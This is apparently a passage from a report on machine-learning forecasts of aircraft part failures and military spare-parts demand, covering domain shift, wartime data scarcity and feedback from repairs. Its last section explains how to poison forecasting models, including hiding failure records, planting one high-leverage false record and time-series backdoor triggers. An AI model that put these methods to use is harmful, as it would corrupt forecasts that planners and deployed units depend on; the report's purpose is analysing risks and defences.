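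The correction fits a straight line to the early decline in the new compressor's surge margin and extends it to the level at which earlier compressors came off the aircraft. This gives a rough lifespan for the new compressor without waiting for it to fail, and the developer uses that lifespan to rescale the time input. In a broader test, Zhang and colleagues trained on 17 compressors at a time and tested on the one left out. The correction cut the average error from 1,276 hours to 426. By the figures in their table, it improved the forecasts for 16 of the 18 compressors and worsened them for the other two, where variation between flights had hidden the early decline. The researchers propose checking the first 20 per cent of a compressor's readings for a clear trend before trusting the correction.

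The results are encouraging but would probably be worse in service. The model predicts the fraction of life remaining, and Zhang and colleagues converted this into hours using each test compressor's actual lifespan, which nobody knows in advance. For the 9,665-hour compressor, the method overestimated the lifespan by 21 per cent. The records also end with planned removals, so the study measures how well the model predicts when an airline removed a compressor, which may not be when it would have failed.

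### C-MAPSS and domain adaptation

Few real records follow a part to the end of its life, so most research uses simulated engines. NASA's C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation) dataset, published in 2008, follows turbofan engines in cruise until they fail. It counts time in cycles, each roughly one flight, and records 21 sensors. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (Wang, Ragab and colleagues, 2025) describes its four subsets.

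| Subset | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Types of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | 6 | 1 |
| FD003 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| FD004 | 249 | 248 | 6 | 2 |

An operating condition is a combination of altitude, speed and throttle setting. The subsets differ in known ways, so researchers can train a model on one and test it on another to see how a change in operating conditions or faults affects it.

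Wang and colleagues did this for all 12 pairs of subsets, first without adjustment and then with eight methods of domain adaptation, which are meant to make data from the old conditions (the source) and the new ones (the target) comparable. In one common design, a first network turns the sensor readings into a set of features, a second predicts remaining life from those features, and a third uses them to predict which dataset an engine came from. Training adjusts the first network to make the life predictions accurate on the source engines while making the third network's task as hard as possible. If this succeeds, the features contain little that is peculiar to either dataset, and the life predictor may work on both. The training does not require the target engines' failure times.

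CADA (contrastive adversarial domain adaptation) had the lowest average error on C-MAPSS. It adds a step that preserves information specific to the target engines, which alignment might otherwise erase. The table groups the 12 transfers by what differs between the two subsets. Error is measured in cycles as root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

| What differs | Average error without adaptation | Average error with CADA |
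|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions only | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Types of fault only | 47.7 | 24.2 |
| Both | 42.2 | 21.3 |
| All 12 transfers | 36.4 | 21.9 |

Adaptation cut the overall error by 40 per cent, and all of the benefit came from transfers where the faults differed. Without adaptation, the largest error (60.8 cycles) came from training on FD003, which has two types of fault, and testing on FD001, which has one. More varied training data did not make the model robust by itself. These results do not show that a change of climate is harmless, because the subsets differ in cruise settings and not in dust or rough handling. Wang and colleagues give no error for a model tested on the subset it was trained on, so it is unclear how much each transfer reduced accuracy.

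Averages can hide dangerous individual errors. Wang and colleagues also used a score that penalises overestimating an engine's life more heavily than underestimating it. Predicting failure 30 cycles too late adds about 19 points, while predicting it 30 cycles too early adds about 9. The transfer from FD003 to FD001 averaged nearly 36,000 points per engine without adaptation and 21 with CADA. The higher average is only possible if at least one forecast was wrong by more than 100 cycles.

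Adaptation can also make a model worse, which researchers call negative transfer. When a model trained on FD001 was tested on FD002, seven of the eight methods increased the error. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two sets were already similar, or that the methods aligned noise along with useful patterns. On N-CMAPSS, a newer simulation that includes climb and descent, CADA had a higher average error than five of the other methods. Someone choosing a method for a new deployment would have no failure data from it to compare the methods on.

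### What a force would lack at the start of a war

Adapting a failure-prediction model to new conditions requires readings from those conditions, which accumulate only as aircraft fly in them. Early readings come mostly from healthy parts, and Wang and colleagues describe the lack of near-failure data as a significant obstacle. If the old dataset covers engines' whole lives and the new one covers only healthy engines, a method that makes the two datasets look alike may match some healthy engines to worn ones. Some methods avoid this by aligning healthy and degraded engines separately, but they need data from both stages.

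Even plentiful readings may not reveal concept shift. In the desert example, wear runs from 0 to 10 both at home and in the desert, so aligning the wear readings changes little and the forecast is still double the true value. The developer needs either some failures in the desert or repeated measurements there that show the faster wear.

Failures may come too late to help. A readiness spares package, the kit of parts that a US Air Force unit takes on deployment, has to last 30 days. If each aircraft flies four hours a day, it flies 120 hours in that time, and the part in the example gains 2.4 units of wear. Only parts that arrived with at least 7.6 units of wear will fail within the 30 days. Those failures would be useful evidence, but they occur after the kit has been packed.

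RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* examined the use of AI to plan these kits and concluded that AI cannot make up for the scarcity of wartime data. One of AI's main limitations here is that it cannot estimate truly rare events, which may be more common in war. RAND also says that regular retraining can keep a model adaptable in wartime. That seems right for a long war, once enough records have come in, but retraining doesn't help much in the first month.

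Background knowledge may partly make up for limited sensor data. *Language-Induced Priors for Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested supplementing an engine's early readings with a written description. On simulated engines from the FD001 dataset, noise hid the trend early in life, and the method significantly reduced the error when only 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the engine's life had been observed. In principle, planners could describe a sandy airfield and a heavy flying schedule before the first flight. But the method was tested on forecasting a sensor reading, the engine's core speed, rather than its remaining life, and the simulation did not include wartime conditions.

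### How early repairs distort the next model

A model's predictions can also change the outcomes they forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. If a forecast leads a mechanic to replace a pump, the predicted failure never happens, and the next model is trained on records that don't include it.

Suppose 100 pumps vibrate strongly and nobody acts on it. Sixty fail within 50 hours, so a model trained on them gives strongly vibrating pumps a 60 per cent chance of failure. Mechanics then replace 90 of the next 100 such pumps immediately, and 6 of the remaining 10 fail. A developer who counts the replaced pumps as survivors records 6 failures in 100. The retrained model gives a 6 per cent chance of failure, which is below the 15 per cent threshold for replacement. Mechanics stop replacing the pumps, and 60 of the next 100 fail.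 Retraining on those failures brings the estimate back to 60 per cent, and the cycle repeats.

The recorded relation between vibration and failure changed because mechanics had acted on the forecasts, although the pumps had not changed. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that introducing a predictor can cause concept shift in this way even if the inputs don't change. Perdomo and colleagues worked out conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model. Retraining can't settle here, because a forecast above 15 per cent leads to records that support one below it, and vice versa.

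Treating the 90 replaced pumps as censored records fixes the bias, provided mechanics chose them without regard to how close they were to failing. The estimate is then 6 failures in 10, which is again 60 per cent, but it is much less certain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 31 to 83 per cent, compared with 50 to 69 per cent for the original 60 in 100. If mechanics had replaced all 100, the records could not show how many would have failed.

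Repairs also change how a machine behaves. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020) notes that maintenance can put a part on a different path to failure, so the eventual failure time is a misleading label for readings taken before the repair. Replacing an old component can change the data enough that an existing model performs worse, according to *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2026).

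*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) discusses three remedies: more complex modelling, controlled interventions, and a hold-out set, meaning a group of cases in which nobody acts on the forecasts. For an air force, a hold-out set would mean leaving suspect parts in place until they fail. That might be acceptable for a cabin light or a pump on a test stand, but not for a fighter's only engine.

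More complex modelling is safer. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* suggests estimating each machine's hidden state of wear and treating maintenance as a change in that state, so that records are useful even if they don't end in failure. Workshops could help by measuring the wear on parts they remove. If a pump has 8 units of wear after 400 hours in the desert, the measurement shows that parts there wear at 2 units per 100 hours, even though the pump never failed. It does not show whether the pump would have failed at 9 units or at 10.

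## Why peacetime supply forecasts can fail in war

Mechanics who doubt a failure prediction can usually inspect the part, but supply planners cannot check their forecasts this way because they choose the spares before the aircraft leave and often order them years before that. Their forecasts are based almost entirely on peacetime flying, and a war can change how often parts fail, which parts fail and how long replacements take to arrive.

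### How the Air Force fills a spares package

The US Air Force uses software called the Aircraft Sustainability Model to choose the contents of a readiness spares package. The Logistics Management Institute, now LMI, created it in the 1970s to plan an earlier type of war reserve kit, according to Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024). The model searches for the kit that keeps the most aircraft available for a given budget. Aerospace & Defense Technology (2024) divides the calculation into four steps, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate.

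The software begins by predicting how many of each part will fail in 30 days. It uses a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If a part averages m failures in 30 days, the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

The next quantity is expected backorders, the average number of requests that the stock cannot fill. Suppose a pump averages four failures and the kit holds four pumps. The shortage is one pump if five fail, two if six fail, and so on. Weighting each shortage by its probability gives an average of 0.78 missing pumps.

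The third step converts backorders into aircraft availability. Each missing pump grounds one aircraft, so a squadron of 24 aircraft loses about 3 per cent of its availability.

Finally, the software ranks possible purchases by how much availability they add per dollar. A fifth pump would cut the expected shortage by 0.37, which is the probability that at least five pumps fail. At $20,000 per pump, that is 0.019 per $1,000. Suppose the kit also holds one valve, which costs $5,000 and averages one failure. A second valve would cut the expected shortage by 0.26, or 0.053 per $1,000, so the software ranks it first, followed by the fifth pump and then a third valve at 0.016 per $1,000.

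The planner buys all the parts from one budget, so a wrong failure rate for one part affects how many of the others the planner buys. If war doubled the pump's average to 8 failures, the best buying sequence would be one valve, then five pumps, then another valve. Software using the peacetime rate would buy only one pump before the third valve.

### RAND's test on the A-10C

RAND examined whether machine learning could improve the first of these steps, the failure forecast. It built several models from historical military data on the A-10C attack aircraft and compared them with the Air Force's existing software.

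The existing method predicted the need for many parts poorly. Machine learning predicted it better, which made the resulting kit "much more cost effective," according to RAND's summary. But updating the existing method with data made it perform nearly as well as the machine-learning model. This suggests that much of the benefit came from fresher data rather than a more sophisticated algorithm. An air force might get most of the improvement by regularly re-estimating its failure rates, which planners could check far more easily than the workings of a neural network.

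RAND's other main finding is that nobody knows whether a kit based on peacetime data would be adequate in war. Its comparison couldn't answer this question, because a model can predict peacetime failures better than other models and still fill the kit with the wrong parts for a war.

RAND advised the Air Force to keep experimenting with machine learning, one part and one type of aircraft at a time. For now, it was practical only as a proof of concept, because extracting the records required scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, and the data then needed considerable cleaning. RAND also recommended leaving the later steps, such as deciding which depot should send which parts to which base, to the existing software. Those decisions would divide the failure records among so many locations that a model would have too few at each to learn from.

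### When the average or the spread is wrong

Suppose the planner has raised the stock of pumps to eight. The table shows how often that would be too few under three assumptions about failures in 30 days.

| Assumption | Average | Variance | Chance that 8 pumps are too few | Stock that cuts the chance to about 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime forecast (Poisson) | 4 | 4 | 2.1% | 8 |
| War doubles the average (Poisson) | 8 | 8 | 40.7% | 14 |
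| Same average, more variable (negative binomial) | 4 | 12 | 10.4% | 13 |

Doubling average demand makes a shortage about 19 times as likely, because a stock that was twice the expected demand now only equals it. In a kit with 200 kinds of part, all with these figures, about four would run short in an ordinary month, and about 81 would if every average doubled.

In the last row, the forecast average is exactly right, yet shortages are about five times as common as the Poisson distribution predicts. A Poisson distribution's variance always equals its average, but real failures may cluster, for example after a dust storm or when a manufacturer delivers a bad batch, and clustering raises the variance. The negative binomial distribution allows for this by letting the failure rate vary from month to month.

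Planners can correct for peacetime clustering of failures because old records show how much monthly failures vary, but those records do not show how much a future war will raise the monthly average.

### Shortages usually cost more than surpluses

A surplus pump wastes money and space, while a missing one can ground an aircraft. Suppose each missing pump costs $150,000 in emergency delivery and lost flying, and each unused pump costs $5,000 in storage and transport. The planner should keep adding pumps until the probability of having enough reaches

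cost of a shortage ÷ (cost of a shortage + cost of a surplus) = 150,000 ÷ 155,000 = 96.8 per cent

With an average of 4 failures, seven pumps are enough 94.9 per cent of the time and eight are enough 97.9 per cent of the time, so the planner should pack eight. With an average of 8, the answer is 14. Packing for the wrong average has these expected costs:

| Pumps in the kit | Average of 4 failures | Average of 8 failures |
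|---|---|---|
| 8 | $25,000 | $173,000 |
| 14 | $50,000 | $35,000 |

If these were the only two kits available, the larger one would be better whenever the chance of wartime demand exceeded about 15 per cent. A model trained on peacetime failures can't estimate that chance, so commanders and planners have to judge it themselves.

Ordinary training often penalises a machine-learning model as much for forecasting one pump too many as for forecasting one too few, but developers can make the penalties unequal. For parts that rarely fail, RAND suggests changing the penalty so that the model tends to overpredict. This makes sense for a cheap part whose absence grounds an aircraft, but stocking every part for the worst case would be expensive and would fill the transport aircraft.

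### Flying hours are a weak guide

Outside the 30-day kits, the Air Force forecasts demand for most repairable parts by multiplying past removals per flying hour by planned flying hours, much as in the earlier engine-seal example. This forecast can fail if the planned hours are wrong or if failures do not rise and fall with flying hours.

Mills, Nowak and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing Cost-Effective Readiness for the U.S. Air Force*, examined both problems for RAND using Air Force data. Errors in planned flying hours usually added about five points to the forecast error, an increase of roughly 15 per cent, except in a year of automatic federal budget cuts. The second problem was worse, because removals of individual parts had virtually no correlation with flying hours. Even perfect knowledge of the hours would have left most of these forecasts poor. The relationship was reasonably good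 only when the researchers added up removals of all the parts on a type of aircraft, but a buyer has to order particular parts.

Forecasts could improve when analysts used past removals directly and gave flying hours less weight or none. Specialists' manual adjustments, on the whole, made forecasts worse. This weakens the case for relying on experts to correct forecasts when a war begins, although Mills and colleagues still consider manual changes necessary for known major events.

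For some aircraft, demand for repairable parts follows the number of sorties (individual flights) more closely than the number of hours flown, according to *Sortie-based aircraft component demand rate to predict requirements*. The difference matters little while flights stay about the same length, but war can change their length. Pyles and Shulman (1995) reported in *United States Air Force Fighter Support in Operation Desert Storm* that during the 1991 Gulf War, deployed US fighters flew about twice as many sorties and about 4.5 times as many hours a day as those at home. For a part that averages 4 failures a month, a forecast based on sorties would rise to about 8, and one based on hours to about 18.

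### Fighter breakdowns in the Gulf War

The same RAND study provides direct evidence of how a war changed the demand for repairs. Pyles and Shulman compared deployed and home-based aircraft of ten types from August 1990 to February 1991. They counted "breaks", faults that a mechanic had to fix before an aircraft's next mission. They had no reliable figures for the parts mechanics needed, so they assumed that demand for parts rose and fell with breaks.

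Eight of the ten aircraft types had about twice as many breaks per sortie during the fighting as home-based aircraft did during the build-up. Many units also doubled their sorties, so their repair workload roughly quadrupled. Before the war, some analysts had expected aircraft to need fewer repairs per sortie in combat, partly because pilots would ignore minor faults.

The timing and direction of the change varied by aircraft. From the start of their deployment, F-15C fighters had two to three times as many breaks per sortie as those at home. Deployed F-16Cs had fewer breaks than those at home at first and more later. The EF-111A, which jams enemy radar, had fewer in almost every month. Doubling every peacetime failure rate would therefore have helped with some aircraft and produced a surplus of parts for others.

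Much of this variation came from tactics. F-111E bombers flew at high altitude and did not need the equipment that guides them close to the ground, so crews would not have noticed if it had failed. EF-111A crews had trouble telling whether their jammers worked, because Iraq used its air defences much less after the first few days. A low number of breaks can therefore mean that faults went undiscovered.

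The standard for recording a break also changed. Crews of the F-117A stealth aircraft reported as serious some navigation faults that they would have considered minor in peacetime, and their unit tightened its accuracy standard for the navigation system. A model trained on peacetime break reports would have predicted breaks by the old standard.

Pyles and Shulman were confident that navigation and targeting systems would make up a much larger share of the F-117A's faults in the war, but the share was 30.6 per cent on deployed aircraft and 29.0 per cent on those at home. Since they guessed the pattern wrong even after the war, they concluded that records from it could not make predictions for the next war more accurate. That may be too pessimistic about machine learning, which could use altitude, sortie length and type of mission as inputs. But a model would need records from several different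 wars to learn how those inputs affect failures, and few such records exist.

The fleet kept flying despite the bad forecasts. For most deployed types, fewer than 10 per cent of aircraft were out of action for lack of parts. The plans for the kits had allowed for up to 25 per cent after 30 days. The Air Force took parts from aircraft at home and set up a daily flight that delivered urgent parts to the region in just over a day. Extra supplies that planners had sent in advance sometimes used transport that could have carried the parts units needed.

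Pyles and Shulman concluded that an air force should invest in flexible repair and transport rather than in more accurate pre-war predictions. A technician who can repair several components can work on whichever one fails, while a spare pump is useful only when a pump fails. This is a strong argument against relying on forecasts, but it assumes that supplies can get through. An enemy that attacked the air routes could stop the daily flights, and the 30-day kit is meant for a period without resupply. The remedy also worked less well for the F-15E, F-111F and F-117A because the Air Force had sent almost all of them to the war, leaving few at home to take parts from.

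### The Defense Logistics Agency's forecasts

DLA's demand forecasts already perform poorly in peacetime, before any wartime demand is added. *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026) reports the agency's own figures. Repeating past demand is 50 per cent accurate, three percentage points better than DLA's published forecast. The article does not define accuracy, but doing worse than this simple method is a poor result on any definition. The published forecast is also 15 per cent too high overall. DLA considers its plans adequate for about 60 per cent of items, too high for 20 per cent and too low for 20 per cent.

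Demand is unusually hard to forecast for the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) because about 80 per cent of its five million items average no orders in a year. Each of its five statistical methods uses only one variable, such as past demand. DLA wants machine-learning models that also use weather, maintenance schedules and planned unit activity. Such a model could account for a deployment before the orders arrive, but it would still have to estimate how the deployment would change demand for each part.

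The results so far are modest, and most come from simulations. DLA tested adding the Army's internal consumption data for parts of the Bradley armoured vehicle, which can reveal steady use that occasional bulk orders hide. In simulations, forecast accuracy improved by 8 per cent for fast-moving items, but almost 80 per cent of items did not benefit. A machine-learning project from 2019, which DLA revived in July 2025, increased average accuracy by 3.5 per cent on a sample of 50,000 items, again in simulation. Bella reports no test under wartime demand. The article cites poor Russian planning in the war in Ukraine as a reason for change, but offers no data on how the war affected demand for parts.

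DLA has made the most progress in predicting delivery times. It trained a model on ten years of purchases to predict how long suppliers would take, and in March 2025 it changed 165,000 delivery estimates based on the model's recommendations. Staff rejected some recommendations. DLA expects the model to reduce the error in these estimates by 32 days.

Better estimates help buyers order at the right time, but they do not make parts arrive sooner. About 70 per cent of the items DLA stocks take more than six months to arrive, and some weapon parts take years. Suppose units use 4 of a certain part each month, regular deliveries replace them, and DLA holds 24 in reserve. New orders take two years to arrive. War doubles consumption to 8 a month, and DLA recognises the change and doubles its orders on the first day. The reserve still runs out after six months, and units then go short by 4 parts a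 month for 18 months, or 72 parts. Only a larger reserve, faster production, more repairs or lower consumption would close the gap.

### The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool

A newer project is designed for war from the start. In February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, awarded Air Space Intelligence and Watchtower Labs prototype contracts for the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool (Jamison, 2026, *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts*). DLA and the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and North America are partners. The tool is meant to forecast what forces will need in large-scale combat, manage distribution weeks ahead and let planners compare courses of action. The announcement included no test results.

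Planning weeks ahead leaves too little time for most purchases, but it may leave enough to move existing stock from one base to another. Moving stock this way suits the flexible supply that worked in 1991. Comparing several possible futures is also more sensible than relying on a single forecast, but each future still needs a failure rate for each part, and recent US records contain no war on the scale the tool is meant for. Developers will have to get those rates from simulations, expert judgement or smaller conflicts, and an error in them would affect every plan the tool compares.

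### How much wartime data retraining needs

RAND proposes regular retraining to address the shortage of wartime data. How quickly retraining could adapt a model to a war depends on how often a part fails.

Suppose war doubles the failure rate of the pump that averages 4 failures in 30 days. A planner wants to detect the change with only about a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm. The table shows how many failures the planner must see and how likely at least that many are to occur.

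| Days of war | Expected failures at the old rate | Expected failures at the doubled rate | Failures needed to raise the alarm | Chance of detecting the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 41% |
| 60 | 8 | 16 | 15 | 63% |
| 90 | 12 | 24 | 20 | 82% |

After a month, the planner will probably have missed the change. The alarm comes only at the ninth failure, when a stock of eight pumps has already run out. For a part that normally fails once a year, it would take 12 years to reach an 82 per cent chance of detection. Estimating a single failure rate is the easiest case, and a model that also has to learn how heat, dust and sortie length affect failures needs more data.

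Combining records speeds this up. Ten squadrons would produce 90 days' worth of data in nine days, provided they flew the same aircraft in similar conditions. A model could learn even faster by assuming that war multiplies the failure rate of every part by the same amount. If all the parts in a fleet together averaged 10 failures a day, a rise to 20 would be clear within a few days. But that assumption is doubtful, because in the Gulf War breaks rose for most aircraft and fell for others. A retrained model may therefore detect a rise in total demand quickly but take much longer to learn which parts a unit needs.

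Planners could start from an assumed wartime rate of 8 pump failures a month instead of the peacetime rate, and give that assumption the same weight as one month of data. If there were 5 failures in the first month, the new estimate would be (8 + 5) ÷ 2 = 6.5. This errs towards a surplus while evidence is scarce, and new records gradually outweigh the assumption. It works well only if the first guess is reasonable, which still requires judgement about a war that has not happened yet.

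Wartime records may also be incomplete. In 1991 the Air Force had not fully extended its maintenance database to the bases in the region. Deployed mechanics logged fewer repairs per sortie than those at home, although Pyles and Shulman inferred from crew reports and interviews that the need for repairs had risen for many aircraft. Some paper records disappeared before anyone could enter them, and staff following normal procedure recorded over the tapes that held the region's supply history from before February 1991. A model retrained on the remaining records could have predicted that aircraft need fewer repairs per sortie in combat.

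## How poisoned training data changes a forecast

The Air Force lost some of its Gulf War supply records by accident. An enemy or a dishonest insider could do similar damage on purpose by poisoning the data. How much the forecast changes depends on what the attacker wants, which records the attacker can access and how much weight the model gives those records.

### Degrading, targeted and backdoor attacks

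The crudest aim is to make all of a model's forecasts less accurate. Someone who scatters errors through a fleet's repair records might raise the forecast error for every part, until planners stop trusting the software. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) call this an availability attack because it deprives users of a working model. It usually takes many false records, and planners are likely to notice the drop in accuracy if anyone is measuring it.

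A targeted attack, which the same researchers call an integrity attack, changes the forecasts for one item or unit and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a model forecasts demand for 500 parts with an average error of 10 per cent, and an attacker raises the error for one fuel pump to 60 per cent. The overall average rises only to 10.1 per cent. A supply office that tracks the average will see nothing wrong, even though its squadrons may run out of pumps.

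A backdoor is even harder to find, because the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. A forecasting model with a backdoor might predict pump demand correctly in every test, then forecast far too little demand whenever the recent readings contain a particular sequence of small rises and falls. The attacker has to alter the training data first and the input later. The second step resembles an evasion attack, except that it exploits a weakness the attacker planted rather than one the model already had.

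### Withholding failures

In the earlier fleet of 100 pumps, 10 failures averaging 300 hours and 90 removals at 500 hours gave an estimate of 4,800 hours between failures. If someone withholds the records of five failures, which also averaged 300 hours, the estimate becomes

(5 × 300 + 90 × 500) ÷ 5 = 46,500 ÷ 5 = 9,300 hours

A planner would then expect about 5 of every 100 new pumps to fail within 500 hours, instead of 10.

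Relabelling the same five failures as routine removals has almost the same effect and gives 9,600 hours. But relabelling leaves five false entries, which an auditor could check against the workshop's own paperwork. Withholding the failures leaves only true records, so the auditor would have to discover that five are missing, perhaps by comparing the number of pumps in the table with the number the air force owns.

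Withholding records can only exaggerate patterns already in the data. If every record shows exactly 2 parts per 100 flying hours, any selection of those records shows the same rate. To change that rate, the attacker has to add or alter records.

### One false record among eleven

Suppose a supply office has ten records like that, running from 100 to 1,000 flying hours in steps of 100. Squadrons used 2 parts in 100 hours, 4 in 200 hours and so on, up to 20 in 1,000 hours. Linear regression fits a straight line to such records by making the total of the squared errors as small as possible. If the line has to pass through the origin (no flying, no demand), its slope is

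slope = sum of (hours × parts) ÷ sum of (hours × hours)

With hours counted in hundreds, the line's slope is 770 ÷ 385 = 2 parts per 100 hours, so it predicts 20 parts at 1,000 hours.

Now someone adds a false eleventh record, in which a squadron flew 1,000 hours and needed no parts. It adds nothing to the top of the fraction and 100 to the bottom. The slope falls to 770 ÷ 485 = 1.59, and the prediction at 1,000 hours falls to 15.9 parts. A false zero at 100 hours would lower the prediction only to 19.9 parts, because it would add just 1 to the bottom of the fraction.

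The slope is an average of the records' usage rates, weighted by the square of each record's flying hours. One record at 1,000 hours therefore counts as much as a hundred records at 100 hours. The false record makes up 9 per cent of the data but has 21 per cent of the weight (100 ÷ 485), so the prediction falls by 21 per cent.

Most regression models don't force the line through the origin. The line passes through the average of the records, here 550 hours and 11 parts. A falsely low record at the average number of hours lowers the whole line a little, while one far from the average also tilts it. If the eleventh record is 11 parts too low and sits at 550 hours, the forecast for 1,000 hours drops by 1 part. If it sits at 1,000 hours, the same error lowers that forecast by 2.8 parts. Statisticians say that a record farther from the average has more leverage. In military data, the records with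 the most leverage would include months of unusually heavy flying, and there are few genuine records of such months to counterbalance a false one.

An attacker who can alter the genuine records can lower the forecast without creating an outlier. Suppose the attacker understates the demand in all ten records by 20 per cent, and for simplicity the example allows fractions of a part. The records now run from 1.6 parts at 100 hours to 16 at 1,000, and the line predicts 16. That is almost the same forecast as the false zero produced, but every record now lies exactly on the line, whereas the false zero lay 15.9 parts below it. A check for outliers would therefore catch the false zero but miss the understated records. Someone would need an independent figure, such as a count of parts that left the warehouse, to find the fraud. However, the attacker would need enough access to change every record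 instead of adding one.

### The attacker's problem and the defender's

Jagielski and colleagues write the attacker's choice as one problem with another inside it:

choose D_p to maximise W(D′, θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ)

The second line represents ordinary training, in which the defender fits the model to all the available records without knowing that some are false. In the first line, the attacker chooses the false records, knowing that the defender will train this way.

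| Symbol | Meaning | In the flying-hours example |
|---|---|---|
| D_tr | The genuine training records | The ten true records |
| D_p | The false records | The record of zero demand at 1,000 hours |
| D_tr ∪ D_p | The two sets combined | All eleven records |
| θ | The numbers that the model learns | The slope of the line |
| L | The error that training minimises | The average squared error on the eleven records |
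| θ* | The model that the defender ends up with | A slope of 1.59 |
| D′ | Clean cases on which the attacker wants errors | 1,000 flying hours, with a true demand of 20 |
| W | The size of the error on those cases | (20 − 15.9)², or about 17 |

An attack is degrading if D′ contains cases from the whole fleet, and targeted if it contains cases from only one pump or one base. If the attacker alters or withholds records, the combined set in the second line is whatever remains after the tampering.

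The example is small enough to solve completely. If the false record has to stay within the range of the genuine ones, up to 1,000 hours and 20 parts, the most damaging choice is zero demand at 1,000 hours. A false record can raise the forecast much less than it can lower it, by 1.2 parts at most, because its demand can't exceed 20.

Larger models have too many possible false records for an attacker to try them all. Jagielski and colleagues copy real records and move their outcomes towards the opposite extreme, then adjust the copies in small steps and refit the model to see whether the damage has grown. They found that the most effective false records tend to lie at the edges of the permitted range, as the one in the example does.

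This method assumes that the attacker knows the training data. The researchers also tested it with an attacker who knows the type of model and its inputs but has only a similar set of records. In most of these tests, the attack did about as much damage as the fully informed one. House prices were the exception, where one model's error was 52 per cent lower than under the informed attack and another's was 78 per cent higher. Keeping the training records secret may therefore offer only limited protection.

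### Experiments on regression

The experiments described from here on used civilian data or simulations. None of them involved a military system.

Jagielski and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic one of poisoning in linear regression. Earlier research had mostly dealt with classification, where an attacker can only switch one label for another, such as spam for not spam. In regression the outcome is a number, and the attacker can choose that number as well as the other details of the record.

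They tested attacks meant to make a model's predictions less accurate, using three public datasets on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each and made between 4 and 20 per cent of the training data false. In the worst case, the poisoned model's average squared error was about 156 times that of the clean model. A simpler attack, which relied mainly on the averages and spread of the data, ran in a fraction of a second and was usually somewhat less effective.

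Poisoning 20 per cent of the warfarin records led one model to change the dose by at least 139 per cent for half the patients. At 8 per cent, the researchers report a change of 75 per cent for half the patients. A fifth of the records is a lot to falsify, and a doctor would probably question a dose that had more than doubled, but a supply officer might accept a forecast that was 20 per cent too low. The researchers did not test targeted attacks, though they point out that the same mathematics applies.

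The attacks were less effective on the loan data, where even the clean model made large errors because the outcomes did not follow a straight line. Orders for spare parts probably resemble the loans in this respect, given how poorly LMI's models predicted them. Poisoning might therefore increase the error by a smaller factor, but false records would also be harder to spot among so much real variation.

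*Bi-level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (Billah, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to the energy use of appliances in one low-energy house. Here "bi-level" means that the attacker corrupts readings both on their way to the server and during training. In the paper's example, the clean model predicted a reading of 580 watt-hours almost exactly. Poisoning 1 per cent of the data changed the forecast by 23 to 44 per cent, depending on the type of regression, and poisoning 4 per cent changed it by 95 to 118 per cent.

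The paper's table continues up to 10 per cent poisoning, where the change reaches 288 per cent, but the figures from 5 per cent onwards look calculated rather than measured. Apart from rounding, each equals the figure four rows above it plus the figure for 4 per cent, a pattern that measurements would be unlikely to follow for three models. The earlier figures are erratic, and for one model 3 per cent poisoning did less damage than 2 per cent. A small share of false data can plausibly distort an energy forecast badly, but this study is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

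### Backdoors in time-series forecasters

A time-series forecaster predicts the next values of a sequence from its recent values. It might use twelve months of orders for several parts to forecast orders for the next twelve. Developers train it on overlapping windows cut from the records, each containing a stretch of history and the values that followed.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, presented what they believe to be the first backdoor attack on models that forecast several variables at once. The attacker inserts a short trigger into the historical data and replaces the values that followed with a chosen pattern, such as a cone-shaped peak. A model trained on the altered data learns to predict that pattern after the trigger. The attacker designs the trigger using a stand-in model, and so doesn't need to know which model the victim will train.

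The attack was tested on five public datasets, three on road traffic, one on weather and one on electricity equipment. The models used 12 time steps to predict the next 12. When the input contained the trigger, the average error measured against the attacker's pattern was 44 to 84 per cent lower for poisoned models than for clean ones. On ordinary inputs, the poisoned models were about as accurate as clean ones. Their error rose from 17.3 to 18.2 on one traffic dataset and fell on the weather data.

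The researchers describe the attack as sparse because it selects 3 per cent of the time points and 30 per cent of the variables. But each selected point involves four time steps of trigger and seven of false outcome. If none of these overlapped, the attack would alter a third of the time steps in the chosen variables, or about a tenth of all readings. In *TimeGuard*, another group (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same attack against 13 existing defences and found that most gave little protection.

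Another experiment on one of the traffic datasets showed that a backdoor is easiest to plant at time points where a model trained on clean data already forecasts badly. If the same is true of supply data, backdoors would be easiest to plant in the records of rarely ordered parts and unusual operations.

Forecasts that reach many steps ahead are harder for an attacker to steer. In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the BackTime attack on forecasts of 96 to 720 steps, using an electricity dataset, and found that it moved them only slightly towards the attacker's pattern. Their own attack got 40 to 55 per cent closer than BackTime, even at 720 steps. But it requires a much more powerful attacker, who trains the model for the victim and can change the training procedure as well as the data.

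A step can be any length of time, so this limit may do little to protect supply forecasts. The eight months that LMI tried to forecast would be about 240 steps in daily data but only 8 in monthly data. Eight steps is within the range where altered data alone were enough in the BackTime tests.

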